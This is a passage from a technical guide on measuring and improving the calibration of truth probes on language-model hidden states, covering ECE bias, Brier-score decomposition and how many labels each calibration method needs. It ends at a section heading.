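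The formula above uses the probability that a claim is true, but many papers instead use confidence, the probability of whichever answer the classifier favours, and compare it with accuracy. Suppose a probe gives half of its claims 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and that 30% and 90% of them are true. Every probability is 0.1 too low, so the ECE is 0.1. But the confidence is 0.8 for every claim, and the probe is right 70% of the time in one group and 90% in the other, for an average of 80%. The confidence version of ECE is therefore zero, so it misses the kind of error that a shifted base rate causes. Roelofs and colleagues also change the formula, squaring the gaps before averaging and taking the square root at the end, which gives more weight to large gaps.

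### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over the test claims, and it needs no bins. For a claim that is true with probability q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Like log loss, the Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that it is best on average when p = q.

When the probe has only a few distinct outputs, a formula from the meteorologist Allan Murphy splits the Brier score exactly into three parts:

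Brier score = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ (n_k/N) × (ȳ_k − ȳ)² + Σ (n_k/N) × (p_k − ȳ_k)²

Here ȳ is the base rate, and the sums run over the groups of claims with the same output p_k. The term ȳ(1 − ȳ), the uncertainty, depends only on the base rate. The subtracted term, the resolution, measures how much the frequencies in the groups differ from the base rate, so separating true claims from false ones lowers a probe's Brier score. The last term is the miscalibration.

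In the 100-claim example, the uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The groups have frequencies of 0.20 and 0.90, both 0.35 from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.35² = 0.1225.

| Probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.315 | 0.271 | 0.2475 | 0.1225 | 0.146 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.21 | 0.192 | 0.2475 | 0.1225 | 0.067 |
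| Platt scaling | 0 | 0.125 | 0.2475 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| Base rate for every claim | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling change only the miscalibration part of the Brier score, because they give each group of claims a new probability without changing which claims are in the group. Isotonic regression often merges groups, which can also reduce resolution. The raw probabilities have a worse Brier score than the base rate, so by this measure, predicting the base rate for every claim would be better than using the probe's raw probabilities.

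The miscalibration term is in squared units, which makes it look small. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends taking its square root, which gives 0.38 for the raw probabilities and 0.26 after temperature scaling. A few papers follow Brier's original definition, which adds the squared errors for both classes and so doubles every score. A constant output of 0.5 always scores 0.25, which Bao and colleagues use as their random baseline. If only 10% of the claims are true, however, a constant output of 0.1 scores 0.09, so a probe has to score below that.

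Log loss splits in the same way. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.688 and the resolution is 0.275, and the miscalibration falls from 0.494 to 0.143 with temperature scaling and to 0 with Platt scaling. The three measures weight the raw errors differently. The claims with a raw probability of 0.999, of which 90% are true, account for 3% of the miscalibration in the Brier score, 16% of the ECE and 38% of the miscalibration in the log loss. Log loss is therefore also useful to anyone who plans to act on very high probabilities without checking the claims.

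Continuous outputs complicate this split. If every claim has a different output, each group contains one claim and the group's frequency is that claim's label, so the formula counts the whole Brier score as miscalibration. Binning avoids this, but *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the formula then describes a different probe, one that gives every claim its bin's average probability.

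All the figures in the table are in-sample, because both methods were fitted to the same 100 claims used to evaluate them. Platt scaling's ECE of 0 is not evidence of a good map, because its two parameters can match the two groups almost regardless of the labels. Testing whether the probabilities remain calibrated on new data requires claims that were not used to train the probe or fit the map.

### Why a calibrated probe fails the test

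On a test set, even a perfectly calibrated probe has an ECE above zero. Suppose a bin contains n claims and each is true with probability p, exactly as stated. The share that turns out to be true has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). It is roughly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about

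√(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling between bins. The table gives the ECE they produce for a perfectly calibrated probe with the same number of examples in each bin.

| Claims per bin | All probabilities near 0.5 | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | All near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
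| 50 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

At p = 0.5, lowering the ECE floor to 0.05 takes about 64 claims per bin, or 640 claims with ten bins and 960 with fifteen. If 200 claims are paraphrased pairs covering 100 facts, and both versions of a fact usually land in the same bin, the floor is closer to that for 100 claims. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives a similar floor for the squared version of ECE, about K/(6N) for K well-filled bins, N claims and evenly spread probabilities. For 200 claims in ten bins, that is 0.0083, with a square root of 0.09.

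Whether a probe meets a fixed threshold such as "ECE below 0.05" depends on the size of the test set as well as the probe's calibration. With 200 independent claims in ten equal-count bins, a perfectly calibrated probe whose outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an expected ECE of 0.07 and would fail nearly nine times in ten. Even with enough claims to lower the expected ECE to 0.05, it would fail about half the time.

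A better test compares the observed ECE with what chance would produce. The simulation used for consistency bands also gives an ECE for each simulated set of labels, and an observed ECE above 95% of these is evidence of miscalibration. With 200 claims, that threshold is about 0.10. The floor also helps in interpreting published results. Kale's probes had 400 test examples per domain, so with ten bins the floor would be about 0.05. Their ECEs ranged from 0.10 to 0.48, so most of that error must be real miscalibration. Mishra and colleagues tested their calibration maps on 50 questions with two answers each. With ten bins, the floor would be about 0.10, so only large errors would be detectable.

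Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias for realistic score distributions. They fitted simple curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, then generated artificial data from the curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The usual ECE was most inflated when the model was perfectly calibrated, and equal-count bins were consistently less biased than equal-width ones. In a separate simulation with evenly spread scores, only calibration errors above 10 percentage points could be detected reliably with fewer than 500 test cases, and detecting an error of 2 points required more than 10,000.

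Showing that an error is small takes many claims too. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives an upper bound for the true binned error that holds for any data. At 95% confidence, the bound is the observed ECE plus √(6/N). For 200 claims this adds 0.17, so even an observed ECE of 0 would not rule out a true value of 0.15. Showing that the binned error is below 0.05 would take at least 2,400 claims.

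### What a low ECE can hide

Predicting the base rate for every claim gives an ECE of 0 in the 100-claim example. On a test set, the ECE is slightly above zero because the base rate varies from sample to sample. With 200 claims and a base rate near one half, the expected ECE is about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the perfectly calibrated probe with varied outputs. Choosing between them by ECE would therefore favor the base-rate prediction, even though it doesn't distinguish one claim from another.

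*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) shows that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be less useful for making decisions than a slightly miscalibrated one. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%. Another says 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right, but on the remaining days says 49% when the chance is 51%, or 51% when the chance is 49%. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, but the second is at least as useful for every decision and usually far more useful.

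Any map that reduces the number of distinct outputs gets part of the same advantage. An isotonic map with four equally common outputs fills at most four bins. With 200 test claims, the noise floor of its calibration error is about 0.05, compared with 0.07 for a Platt map that fills ten bins, even if both maps are perfectly calibrated. A difference of 0.02 between the two methods could therefore come entirely from how calibration error is measured.

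Binning can also hide real errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that the true binned error never exceeds the true ECE, which compares each distinct output with the frequency of true claims at that output, and gives an example where the binned error is much smaller. Suppose a probe's outputs are spread evenly between 0.495 and 0.505, and the claims in the middle half of that range are all true while the others are all false. Each probability is then off by about 0.5, but with two bins divided at 0.5, about half the claims in each bin are true and the binned error is 0.0025.

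With continuous outputs, no finite sample can rule out such fine patterns, so no method can give a useful upper bound on the true ECE that holds for all data. The same book proves that a map which replaces each output with its bin's frequency can have a guaranteed upper bound on its ECE, while a strictly increasing map such as temperature scaling cannot. This worst-case result does not mean that Platt scaling is less well calibrated on probe scores, where the share of true claims presumably changes smoothly with the score.

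The most serious problem arises when someone optimises ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) defines a measure as truthful if predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error, and ECE does not meet this definition. In the paper's example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A predictor that outputs the true probabilities never repeats a value, so without bins each prediction is compared with a single label of 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3.

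Binning reduces this penalty but does not remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all the probabilities in a test set with their average never raises the ECE, with or without bins, whatever the labels are. Tuning a probe's regularisation or temperature to minimise ECE therefore favours settings that make its outputs more alike. The Brier score and log loss do not have this bias, because both are proper scoring rules.

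### Reducing the bias

Several estimators keep the idea of a calibration error but correct for noise. The debiased estimator works with squared gaps. From each bin's squared gap it subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance,

ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)

then averages over the bins and takes the square root. For the raw probabilities in the 100-claim example, the correction lowers the result only from 0.382 to 0.379, so almost none of the error is noise. For Platt scaling, the average before the square root is negative, and the user has to report it as zero.

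The correction cannot recover errors that cancel within a bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that when the model is miscalibrated, a debiased estimate still differs from the true error, by an amount that shrinks as the bins become narrower. But narrower bins hold fewer claims, which makes the estimate noisier. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives bounds on the bias for equal-width and equal-count bins, and the number of bins that minimises those bounds. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the best number of equal-count bins for estimating the curve in a reliability diagram grows with the cube root of the sample size. Using the cube root itself as a rough guide gives 6 bins for 200 claims and 10 for 1,000.

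Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data, starting with two equal-count bins and adding more as long as the share of true claims never falls from one bin to the next. In their simulations, this method had the lowest bias for realistic, miscalibrated models, while the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated ones. They also used each measure to pick a calibration method for each of the ten image classifiers. Their picks matched the best available estimate of the right choice three times with the usual ECE and seven times with their own measure.

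Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, remove the bins and the upward bias together. Their starting point is that a calibrated probe leaves nothing for a further calibration map to correct. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the test claims into folds.
2. For each fold, fit a new calibration map to the probe's outputs and labels in the other folds.
3. For each claim in the fold, check whether the new map would raise or lower its probability p. Record y − p if it would raise it and p − y if it would lower it.
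4. Average the recorded values.

In the 100-claim example, the new map would lower both raw probabilities, so the recorded values average 0.531 in one group and 0.099 in the other. The result is again 0.315. If the probe is perfectly calibrated, the direction of the proposed change is unrelated to the held-out labels, so the expected result is zero. Noise therefore doesn't push the average estimate above zero, and individual estimates can be negative.

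This method is biased in the other direction. It underestimates the error when the new map misses some of the miscalibration, so on average it gives a lower bound. With few test claims, the new map will often be poor. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting. In tests on data modelled on real classifiers, where the true error was known, their estimator was among the most accurate of 17 for two-class problems.

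Smooth ECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby probabilities and sets the width of the neighbourhood automatically. It also produces a smooth reliability diagram, so a small change in a probability no longer moves a claim from one bin to another. But Berta and colleagues note that it measures a smoothed error, not the ECE itself.

A related measure, the distance to calibration, is the smallest average change that would make the probabilities perfectly calibrated. For the probe with outputs between 0.495 and 0.505, it is at most 0.0025, because changing every output to 0.5 would calibrate them perfectly. Many users would consider such a low value wrong for a probe that could have separated true from false claims perfectly. The distance has an upper bound that holds for any data, but at 95% confidence the bound adds √(6/N) and an allowance for bin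 width, so it is of little use with a few hundred claims.

### Diagrams without bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues fit isotonic regression to the test claims, with the stated probability as the score, and plot the fitted curve against the diagonal. Nobody has to choose bins, because each flat stretch of the curve acts as one and the algorithm sets where it begins and ends. Two people with the same data therefore draw the same diagram. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, this curve was closer to the true one than binned estimates at every sample size and with every binning rule they tried.

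The fitted values can also be used to split any proper score into parts without bins. Miscalibration is the score of the stated probabilities minus the score of the fitted values, and resolution is the score of the base rate minus the score of the fitted values. Neither can be negative. For the rain forecasts in Niamey, the base rate had a Brier score of 0.244. A leading European weather model scored 0.266, with a miscalibration of 0.066 and a resolution of 0.044. A simple statistical forecast scored 0.206, with a miscalibration of 0.017 and a resolution of 0.056. The weather model's forecasts contained information about rain, but like the raw probe's scores in the 100-claim example, they were so badly calibrated that the base rate scored better.

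This isotonic fit is only for judging the probabilities. It is unsuitable as the final calibration map because it is fitted to the test labels, and for the same reason it overstates miscalibration in small samples. In the ten-claim example for isotonic regression, Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.183 and the isotonic fit 0.133, which implies a miscalibration of 0.05, or 0.22 after taking the square root. Ten labels are too few to establish an error of that size, and most of it may come from the flexibility of the isotonic fit. The consistency bands are therefore as necessary here as in a binned diagram. The curve also flattens real reversals, as any isotonic fit does.

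### A truthful calibration measure

Hartline and colleagues found a calibration measure that does not reward misreporting, which they call the averaged two-bin calibration error:

1. Pick a boundary between 0 and 1 at random, and divide the claims into those with probabilities below it and those at or above it.
2. On each side, add up p − y over all the claims and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by N².
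4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

Unlike squared ECE, the method doesn't divide each total by the number of claims in its bin. As a result, the expected error equals the error computed with the true probabilities in place of the labels, plus Σ q(1 − q)/N², where q is the true probability of each claim. This extra term is noise that doesn't depend on the stated probabilities. Stating the true probabilities makes the rest zero, so no other strategy has a lower expected error.

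In the 100-claim example, the measure is 0.092 for the raw probabilities and 0.027 after temperature scaling. These values are hard to interpret on their own, and the noise term depends on the test set, so they are best used to compare maps on the same claims. A truthful measure can also give an uninformative probe a low error. Suppose that new samples of 100 claims come from a population where half the claims are true with probability 0.2 and the rest with probability 0.9. Stating those probabilities gives an expected error of 0.00125, and stating 0.55 for every claim gives 0.0025. The true probabilities have the lower error, but both errors are far below 0.027. Any sound calibration measure will give a low error for stating the base rate in large samples, because the base rate is calibrated.

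### What to report

The main result should be the Brier score and log loss on the test set, before and after calibration, alongside the scores from always predicting the base rate. CalArena, a large comparison of calibration methods, also ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score. AUROC should appear with these scores because it shows whether the probe can rank the claims. If AUROC changes after temperature scaling, or after Platt scaling with a positive slope, the cause is a coding mistake or rounding.

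A report should include a reliability diagram with intervals and counts alongside the numbers. If it gives an ECE, it should also state the number and type of bins, whether the bins hold probabilities or confidences, the number of test claims and facts, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated probe would have with the same outputs. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether an ECE of 0.07 is all noise or reflects real miscalibration.

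Confidence intervals for the scores should account for the grouping of claims by fact, and the standard way to compute them is the bootstrap. The researcher draws facts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set, takes all the claims about each one, and recomputes the scores. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. To compare two maps, the researcher should compute the difference between their scores in every repetition, because the same hard claims raise both scores. If the 100 claims of the example were test claims about 100 different facts, Platt scaling's Brier score would be 0.067 lower than temperature scaling's, with an interval for the difference from about 0.02 to 0.11.

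The bootstrap works poorly for ECE. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the test set, so for a well-calibrated probe the resampled ECEs are typically about 1.4 times as large as the original. The bootstrap interval can lie mostly above the observed value. It is better to report the range from the simulation that assumes perfect calibration.

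## How many labels each method needs

A calibration map has few parameters, but it can still overfit. Its log loss on new claims is higher than the true curve's because of misfit and noise. Misfit is the extra loss that would remain even with unlimited labels, because no setting of the map's parameters matches the true curve. Noise is the extra loss from fitting the parameters to a limited set of claims. A more flexible map has less misfit but more noise, so the best choice of map depends on the number of labels.

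### How fast the noise shrinks

If some setting of the parameters matches the true curve exactly, there is no misfit, and the excess log loss comes only from noise. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) restate a classical result for this case in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*. For a model with k parameters fitted to n cases, 2n times the excess log loss tends to a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean k, so the expected excess is about k/(2n). This is about 1/n for Platt scaling, which is a logistic regression with two parameters, and about 1/(2n) for temperature scaling, which has one parameter.

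With 100 labels, Platt scaling's expected excess loss is 0.01. A predicted probability that is off by 7 percentage points when the true probability is 0.5, or by 4 points when it is 0.9, adds about the same loss. The excess depends on which examples are in the calibration set, and about one set in 20 would give an excess above 0.03.

Isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters, because the number of steps grows with the data. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, review what is known about its average squared error. The error is at most a constant times

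(σ²V/n)^(2/3)

plus a smaller term, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and V is the total rise of the true curve. Neither depends on n, so the error shrinks as n^(−2/3).

| Calibration labels | Temperature scaling, 1/(2n) | Platt scaling, 1/n | Isotonic regression, n^(−2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
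| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The columns for the first two methods give excess log loss, while the last gives squared error in the probability, without its constant factor, so only the rates at which these values fall with more labels are comparable. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 divides Platt scaling's noise by 100 but isotonic regression's by only about 22.

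Temperature scaling has half the noise of Platt scaling, but this helps only if the true intercept B is very close to zero. If the correct probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, leaving out the intercept raises log loss by about B²/12, so Platt scaling is better with more than about 6/B² labels. This threshold is 150 labels if B is 0.2, which moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.55, and 24 labels if B is 0.5.

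If the raw probabilities have an excess log loss below 1/n (0.02 with 50 labels), Platt scaling will on average make them worse, because fitting it to n labels adds noise.

### Why isotonic regression wins in the end

More labels reduce the error from noise but not the error from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. In the earlier plateau example, where 20% of the claims at a logit of 1 and 90% of those at 4 and 7 were true, the best sigmoid's log loss is about 0.04 higher than that of the true frequencies. Platt scaling's total excess is roughly 0.05 with 100 labels and still 0.04 with 10,000. If the true curve never falls, isotonic regression's excess keeps shrinking towards zero as labels are added, so with enough labels it beats Platt scaling whenever the true curve is not a sigmoid.

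The number of labels isotonic regression needs to outperform Platt scaling depends on how badly the sigmoid fits. The methods can be compared by how much their errors increase the Brier score. If the correct probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then under large-sample theory, noise from fitting on n labels increases the expected score by about 0.32/n for Platt scaling and 0.2 × n^(−2/3) for isotonic regression. Isotonic regression therefore has the lower expected Brier score when the sigmoid's mean squared misfit is larger than the second increase minus the first.

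| Calibration labels | Noise, Platt scaling | Noise, isotonic regression | Typical misfit at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0091 | 8 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0020 | 4 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 | 2 percentage points |

These figures are rough, especially at 100 labels, but they show why no single number of labels suits every probe. Isotonic regression catches up with Platt scaling at about 100 labels if the best sigmoid is typically off by 8 points, and at about 10,000 if it is off by 2.

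Isotonic regression also needs fewer labels for some curves than for others. Guntuboyina and Sen explain that if the true curve is a staircase with few steps, the error shrinks as 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of labels. The plateau example is an extreme case because the logits take only three values, so isotonic regression has at most three numbers to estimate.

### The 1,000-case rule

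A common rule of thumb is to use isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 calibration cases. The scikit-learn guide gives this figure and cites *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005).

In that study, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained ten kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, boosted trees, neural networks, naive Bayes and logistic regression. They used eight two-class problems, among them letter recognition, particle physics and two medical datasets, with 4,000 training cases each. They then varied the calibration set for nine of the ten methods, doubling it from 32 cases up to 8,192. They ran ten trials per problem and averaged the squared error over the eight problems.

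Platt scaling did better with all nine classifiers when the calibration set was smaller than "about 200-1000 cases". With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression always did at least as well. For support vector machines and boosted trees, whose reliability diagrams are sigmoid-shaped, the two calibration methods performed almost identically on large sets. Naive Bayes pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1, which gives its diagram the opposite shape, and isotonic regression was clearly better once there was enough data. Both results fit the expected trade-off between misfit and noise.

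The number of cases at which isotonic regression catches up with Platt scaling also differed between studies. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, a companion paper by the same two researchers that first appeared in 2005, found that Platt scaling did better for boosted trees below about 2,000 cases.

Logistic regression is the classifier in the study that most resembles a truth probe. Calibration barely improved it at any calibration set size and made it worse when the set was small. This finding does not carry over directly to probes, because the study's datasets had at most 200 features for 4,000 training cases, and a probe with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred labels is usually much more miscalibrated.

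Isotonic regression should need more labels to overtake Platt scaling on probes than it did in Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's experiments. They seem to have fitted the sigmoid to predicted probabilities rather than logits, and they report that it struggled in the tails of well-calibrated models and moved those models' outputs away from 0 and 1. Platt scaling fitted to logits can leave such outputs unchanged.

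The rule is therefore an average over old classifiers and datasets, and nobody derived it for probes. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues, 2020) repeats it as a minimum of 1,000 to 2,000 calibration cases, and notes that if only 10% of the data goes to calibration, the whole training set needs at least 10,000 cases. Few truth-probe projects have that many independent facts.

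### Guarantees for maps with bins

Later work proves how many labels are enough for certain maps, without assuming anything about the shape of the true curve. The simplest such map is histogram binning, which sorts the calibration claims by score, divides them into B bins of equal size and gives every new claim the share of true claims in its bin. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of calibration set, the error in every bin is at most

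√( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The proof bounds the sampling error in each bin separately and then adds up the chances of failure. Its main difficulty is that the same claims set the bin edges and the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas show that, once the edges are fixed, the claims strictly between them still behave like independent draws, so using them twice does no harm.

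With α = 0.1 and five bins, the bound is 0.24 for 200 labels and 0.11 for 1,000. Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 labels, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. If there are only around 150 labels and nothing is known about the data, they consider it reasonable to use a single bin, which gives every claim the base rate.

These bounds cover the worst case, and fewer labels are usually enough in practice. Gupta and Ramdas tested the method with ten bins on a credit-default dataset. Their theory requires 1,500 labels to keep the error for a new case to at most 0.1 with 90% probability, but 500 were enough in the experiment. An older version that used separate labels to set the bin edges required 17,500 labels in theory and about 1,000 in practice.

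Histogram binning needs many labels because it estimates each bin's frequency from that bin's labels alone. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, combine it with Platt scaling:

1. Fit a smooth map, such as Platt scaling, to the labelled claims.
2. Sort a second set of claims by their fitted probabilities and divide them into B bins of equal size.
3. Give every new claim in a bin the average fitted probability of a third set of claims in that bin.

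To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, this method needs on the order of 1/ε² + B labelled claims, compared with B/ε² for histogram binning. For an error of 0.05 with ten bins, that is 410 compared with 4,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. It needs fewer labels because the fitted probabilities within a bin vary much less than the labels, which are all 0 or 1. The last two steps don't need labels, so they can use unlabelled claims.

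Kumar and colleagues fit a curve to the scores and then bin its outputs. In an image-classification experiment with 1,000 calibration cases and 100 bins per class, this gave a calibration error 35% lower than histogram binning. But their guarantee is relative to the best curve in the family they fit, so if that family is sigmoids and the true curve is far from one, some misfit can remain after binning. The final binning mainly helps by letting the user measure the calibration error, a benefit that matters little with only 200 labels.

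### What counts as a label

All of these figures assume independent claims. Suppose each fact appears in m versions, and the errors y − p of two versions of the same fact have a correlation of ρ. Then n claims are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 200 claims made of two paraphrases per fact, a correlation of 0.8 gives an effective sample size of 111. If the correlation is 1, it equals the number of facts.

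If the probe is wrong about a fact in a set of true/false pairs, it scores the true version too low and the false version too high. These errors have opposite signs, so they cancel in the estimate of the intercept B, but both lower the estimate of the slope A. The set therefore gives less information about the slope than the same number of independent rows would. It also gives no information about the base rate, which the researcher fixed at one half by making pairs.

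Scoring a claim several times does not add to the evidence from its one label. Alasalmi and colleagues enlarge small calibration sets by repeatedly splitting the data at random, training a classifier on one part and scoring the other. This often improved calibration in their experiments, most of all for random forests and naive Bayes. The gain comes from using the same labels for both training and calibration, as in cross-fitting.

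#### The rarer class

The number of labels in the rarer class limits how well a map can fit. With N+ true and N− false claims, the variance of the estimated base-rate log-odds is about 1/N+ + 1/N−. A balanced set with the same variance would have

4 × N+ × N− / (N+ + N−)

claims. A set of 1,000 claims of which 20 are true is therefore worth only about 78 balanced ones for setting the overall level of the map. The problems in the 2005 study ranged from 3% to 53% positive, so "1,000 cases" meant about 30 cases of the rarer class in one problem and 500 in another.

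In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) observed that class balance affected how many examples they needed to calibrate language models' token probabilities on maths questions. A Llama model answered about 82% of the questions correctly on two datasets and 35% on a harder one, and calibration needed fewer examples on the harder dataset. Ma and colleagues explain that small random samples from the easier datasets contain few confident errors, which makes overconfidence hard to estimate. Fifty examples would contain about 9 errors on an easier dataset and 32 on the harder one.

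They also found that 50 examples were enough for a large drop in ECE, but this is weak evidence that the map has learned the shape of the curve. On the harder dataset, the average probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.62. Giving every answer the same probability, the base rate estimated from 50 labels, would reduce the expected ECE to about 0.05.

Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the model's errors when labels are scarce. Selecting claims by their label changes the base rate, so the user has to correct B afterwards. If false claims are r times as likely as true ones to be selected, the user adds ln r to B.

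#### The range of scores

Selecting claims by their score needs no such correction, because the map estimates how often claims are true at each score. Selecting this way is therefore useful for covering the scores that decisions will depend on. A random sample may contain hardly any claims with very high logits, even if the user plans to accept only those. With Platt scaling, however, if the true curve is not a sigmoid, the fit will be best where the sampled scores are densest, so oversampling one region makes the fit less accurate elsewhere.

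In the 100-claim example, the highest logit is 7, so a logit of 12 is outside the range the labels cover. The fitted map gives a claim with that logit a 0.994 probability of being true. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from 0.967 to 0.999, so between about 1 and 33 in 1,000 such claims could be false. The interval also assumes that the log-odds keep rising in a straight line beyond 7, which the labels can't confirm.

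### Calibrating with about 100 labels

Researchers who work with hidden states often have far fewer than 1,000 calibration labels. The medical probe study by Mishra and colleagues had about 100. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calibrated a small model that reads a language model's hidden states and estimates the risk that an agent's answer is wrong. They fitted a separate calibration map for each of three combinations of dataset and language model, using 118, 103 and 123 examples, and tested each map on 1,024 questions.

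Their map is a two-parameter sigmoid with a positive slope. They first standardise the inputs, which for their own model are logits, and then minimise

average log loss + 0.0005 × a²

where a is the slope. The intercept has no penalty. Shi and colleagues used the same development questions to select models, so their calibration data were not entirely fresh. They report Brier scores only after calibration, so their comparison shows that two parameters are a practical choice at this size, but not how much the map helped.

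Penalising the slope is useful because a good probe can easily separate, or nearly separate, a small calibration set. Chardon and colleagues note that even nearly separable data give overconfident probabilities.

The penalty of Shi and colleagues is light and would lower the slope by about 1% in the 100-claim example. Its main effect is on separable data, where it stops the slope from growing without limit. If half the cases were positive with a standardised logit of 1, and the other half were negative with a standardised logit of −1, the slope would stop at about 5.2 and the outputs would be 0.995 and 0.005. With 118 examples, Platt's softened targets would give more cautious outputs of 0.984 and 0.016.

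### A procedure for a small budget

With up to a few hundred independent facts for calibration, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Standardise the logits and fit Platt scaling with a light penalty on the slope. In scikit-learn's logistic regression, setting C to 1,000/n gives the same penalty as in *LProp*. Fit once without any constraint on the sign of the slope, to check that it is positive.
2. Refit the map on several hundred bootstrap samples of the calibration set, drawing whole facts instead of single claims.
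3. Plot the range of outputs at several logits, including the highest and lowest that will matter in use.
4. Compare the map with the raw probabilities and with one or two freer maps by cross-validation within the calibration set, keeping each fact in one fold. Use log loss, and take the difference between two maps claim by claim.
5. Move to a freer map only if it lowers the held-out log loss by clearly more than the standard error of the difference.

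Standardising the logits keeps the penalty from flattening the map of a probe whose scores are very small.

The bootstrap refits show how much the map would change with another sample of facts. In the 100-claim example, the middle 95% of the outputs would run from about 0.10 to 0.32 at a logit of 1, and from about 0.8 to 0.98 at a logit of 7. A user who accepts claims with a probability of at least 0.9 could not tell whether those at a logit of 7 qualify. The width of these ranges shrinks with the square root of the number of facts, so halving it takes four times as many facts.

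The bootstrap measures how much a Platt fit varies from sample to sample, but every refit assumes a sigmoid, so the ranges can be narrow even when a sigmoid is the wrong shape. The bootstrap is less trustworthy for isotonic regression, because resampling repeats some claims and creates steps that a fresh sample would not have. The width of the Venn–Abers interval is a better guide to how much evidence supports an isotonic fit.

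The user checks for misfit with the comparison in step 4, but this takes many labels. In the plateau example, the sigmoid is wrong by 7 to 13 percentage points in every group, yet it takes about 200 held-out claims for the average difference in log loss between the sigmoid and the true frequencies to reach twice its standard error, because the difference varies so much from claim to claim. With 100 labels, a user will usually keep Platt scaling because there is too little data to show that another method is better.

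If the comparison favours a more flexible map, beta calibration or quadratic scaling is the next method to try. Each has three parameters, so the expected noise is 3/(2n) with n labels, or 0.015 with 100. The user can then try isotonic regression if there are many more labels or if the reliability diagram has a clear plateau. The clipping value for isotonic regression's outputs should be fixed before the comparison.

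### Dividing labels between fitting and testing

Platt scaling needs few calibration labels before an additional label is more useful in the test set. Doubling the calibration set from 100 to 200 claims lowers the expected excess log loss from 0.01 to 0.005. In the 100-claim example, the log loss of individual claims has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so an average over 100 test claims has a standard error of about 0.06, six times the expected excess log loss from fitting the map on 100 labels.

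For 300 facts left over after training, a sensible split for Platt scaling is about 100 for fitting and 200 for testing. Testing on 200 facts is enough to detect large errors and to compare the map with the base rate, but the noise floor of ECE is too high to confirm a low value. If isotonic regression is likely to be needed, it is better to reverse the proportions, and better still to collect more labels.

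With fewer than about 150 facts, holding out a separate test set leaves too few facts to either fit the map or test it well. The user can instead split the facts into five folds, fit the map on each set of four, apply it to the remaining fold, and pool the held-out probabilities. This works best when the user has already settled on Platt scaling, because using the same folds to choose between maps and score the winner biases the score. If the user hasn't settled on a map, they have to repeat the choice within each set of four folds.

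After testing, the user can refit the chosen map on all the labels, including those of the test claims. The refitted map should be slightly better than the tested map because it uses more data. But no unused claims remain to test it, so the published test scores should be those of the tested map. The two maps should give similar outputs across the range of logits.

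## What comparisons of the methods have found

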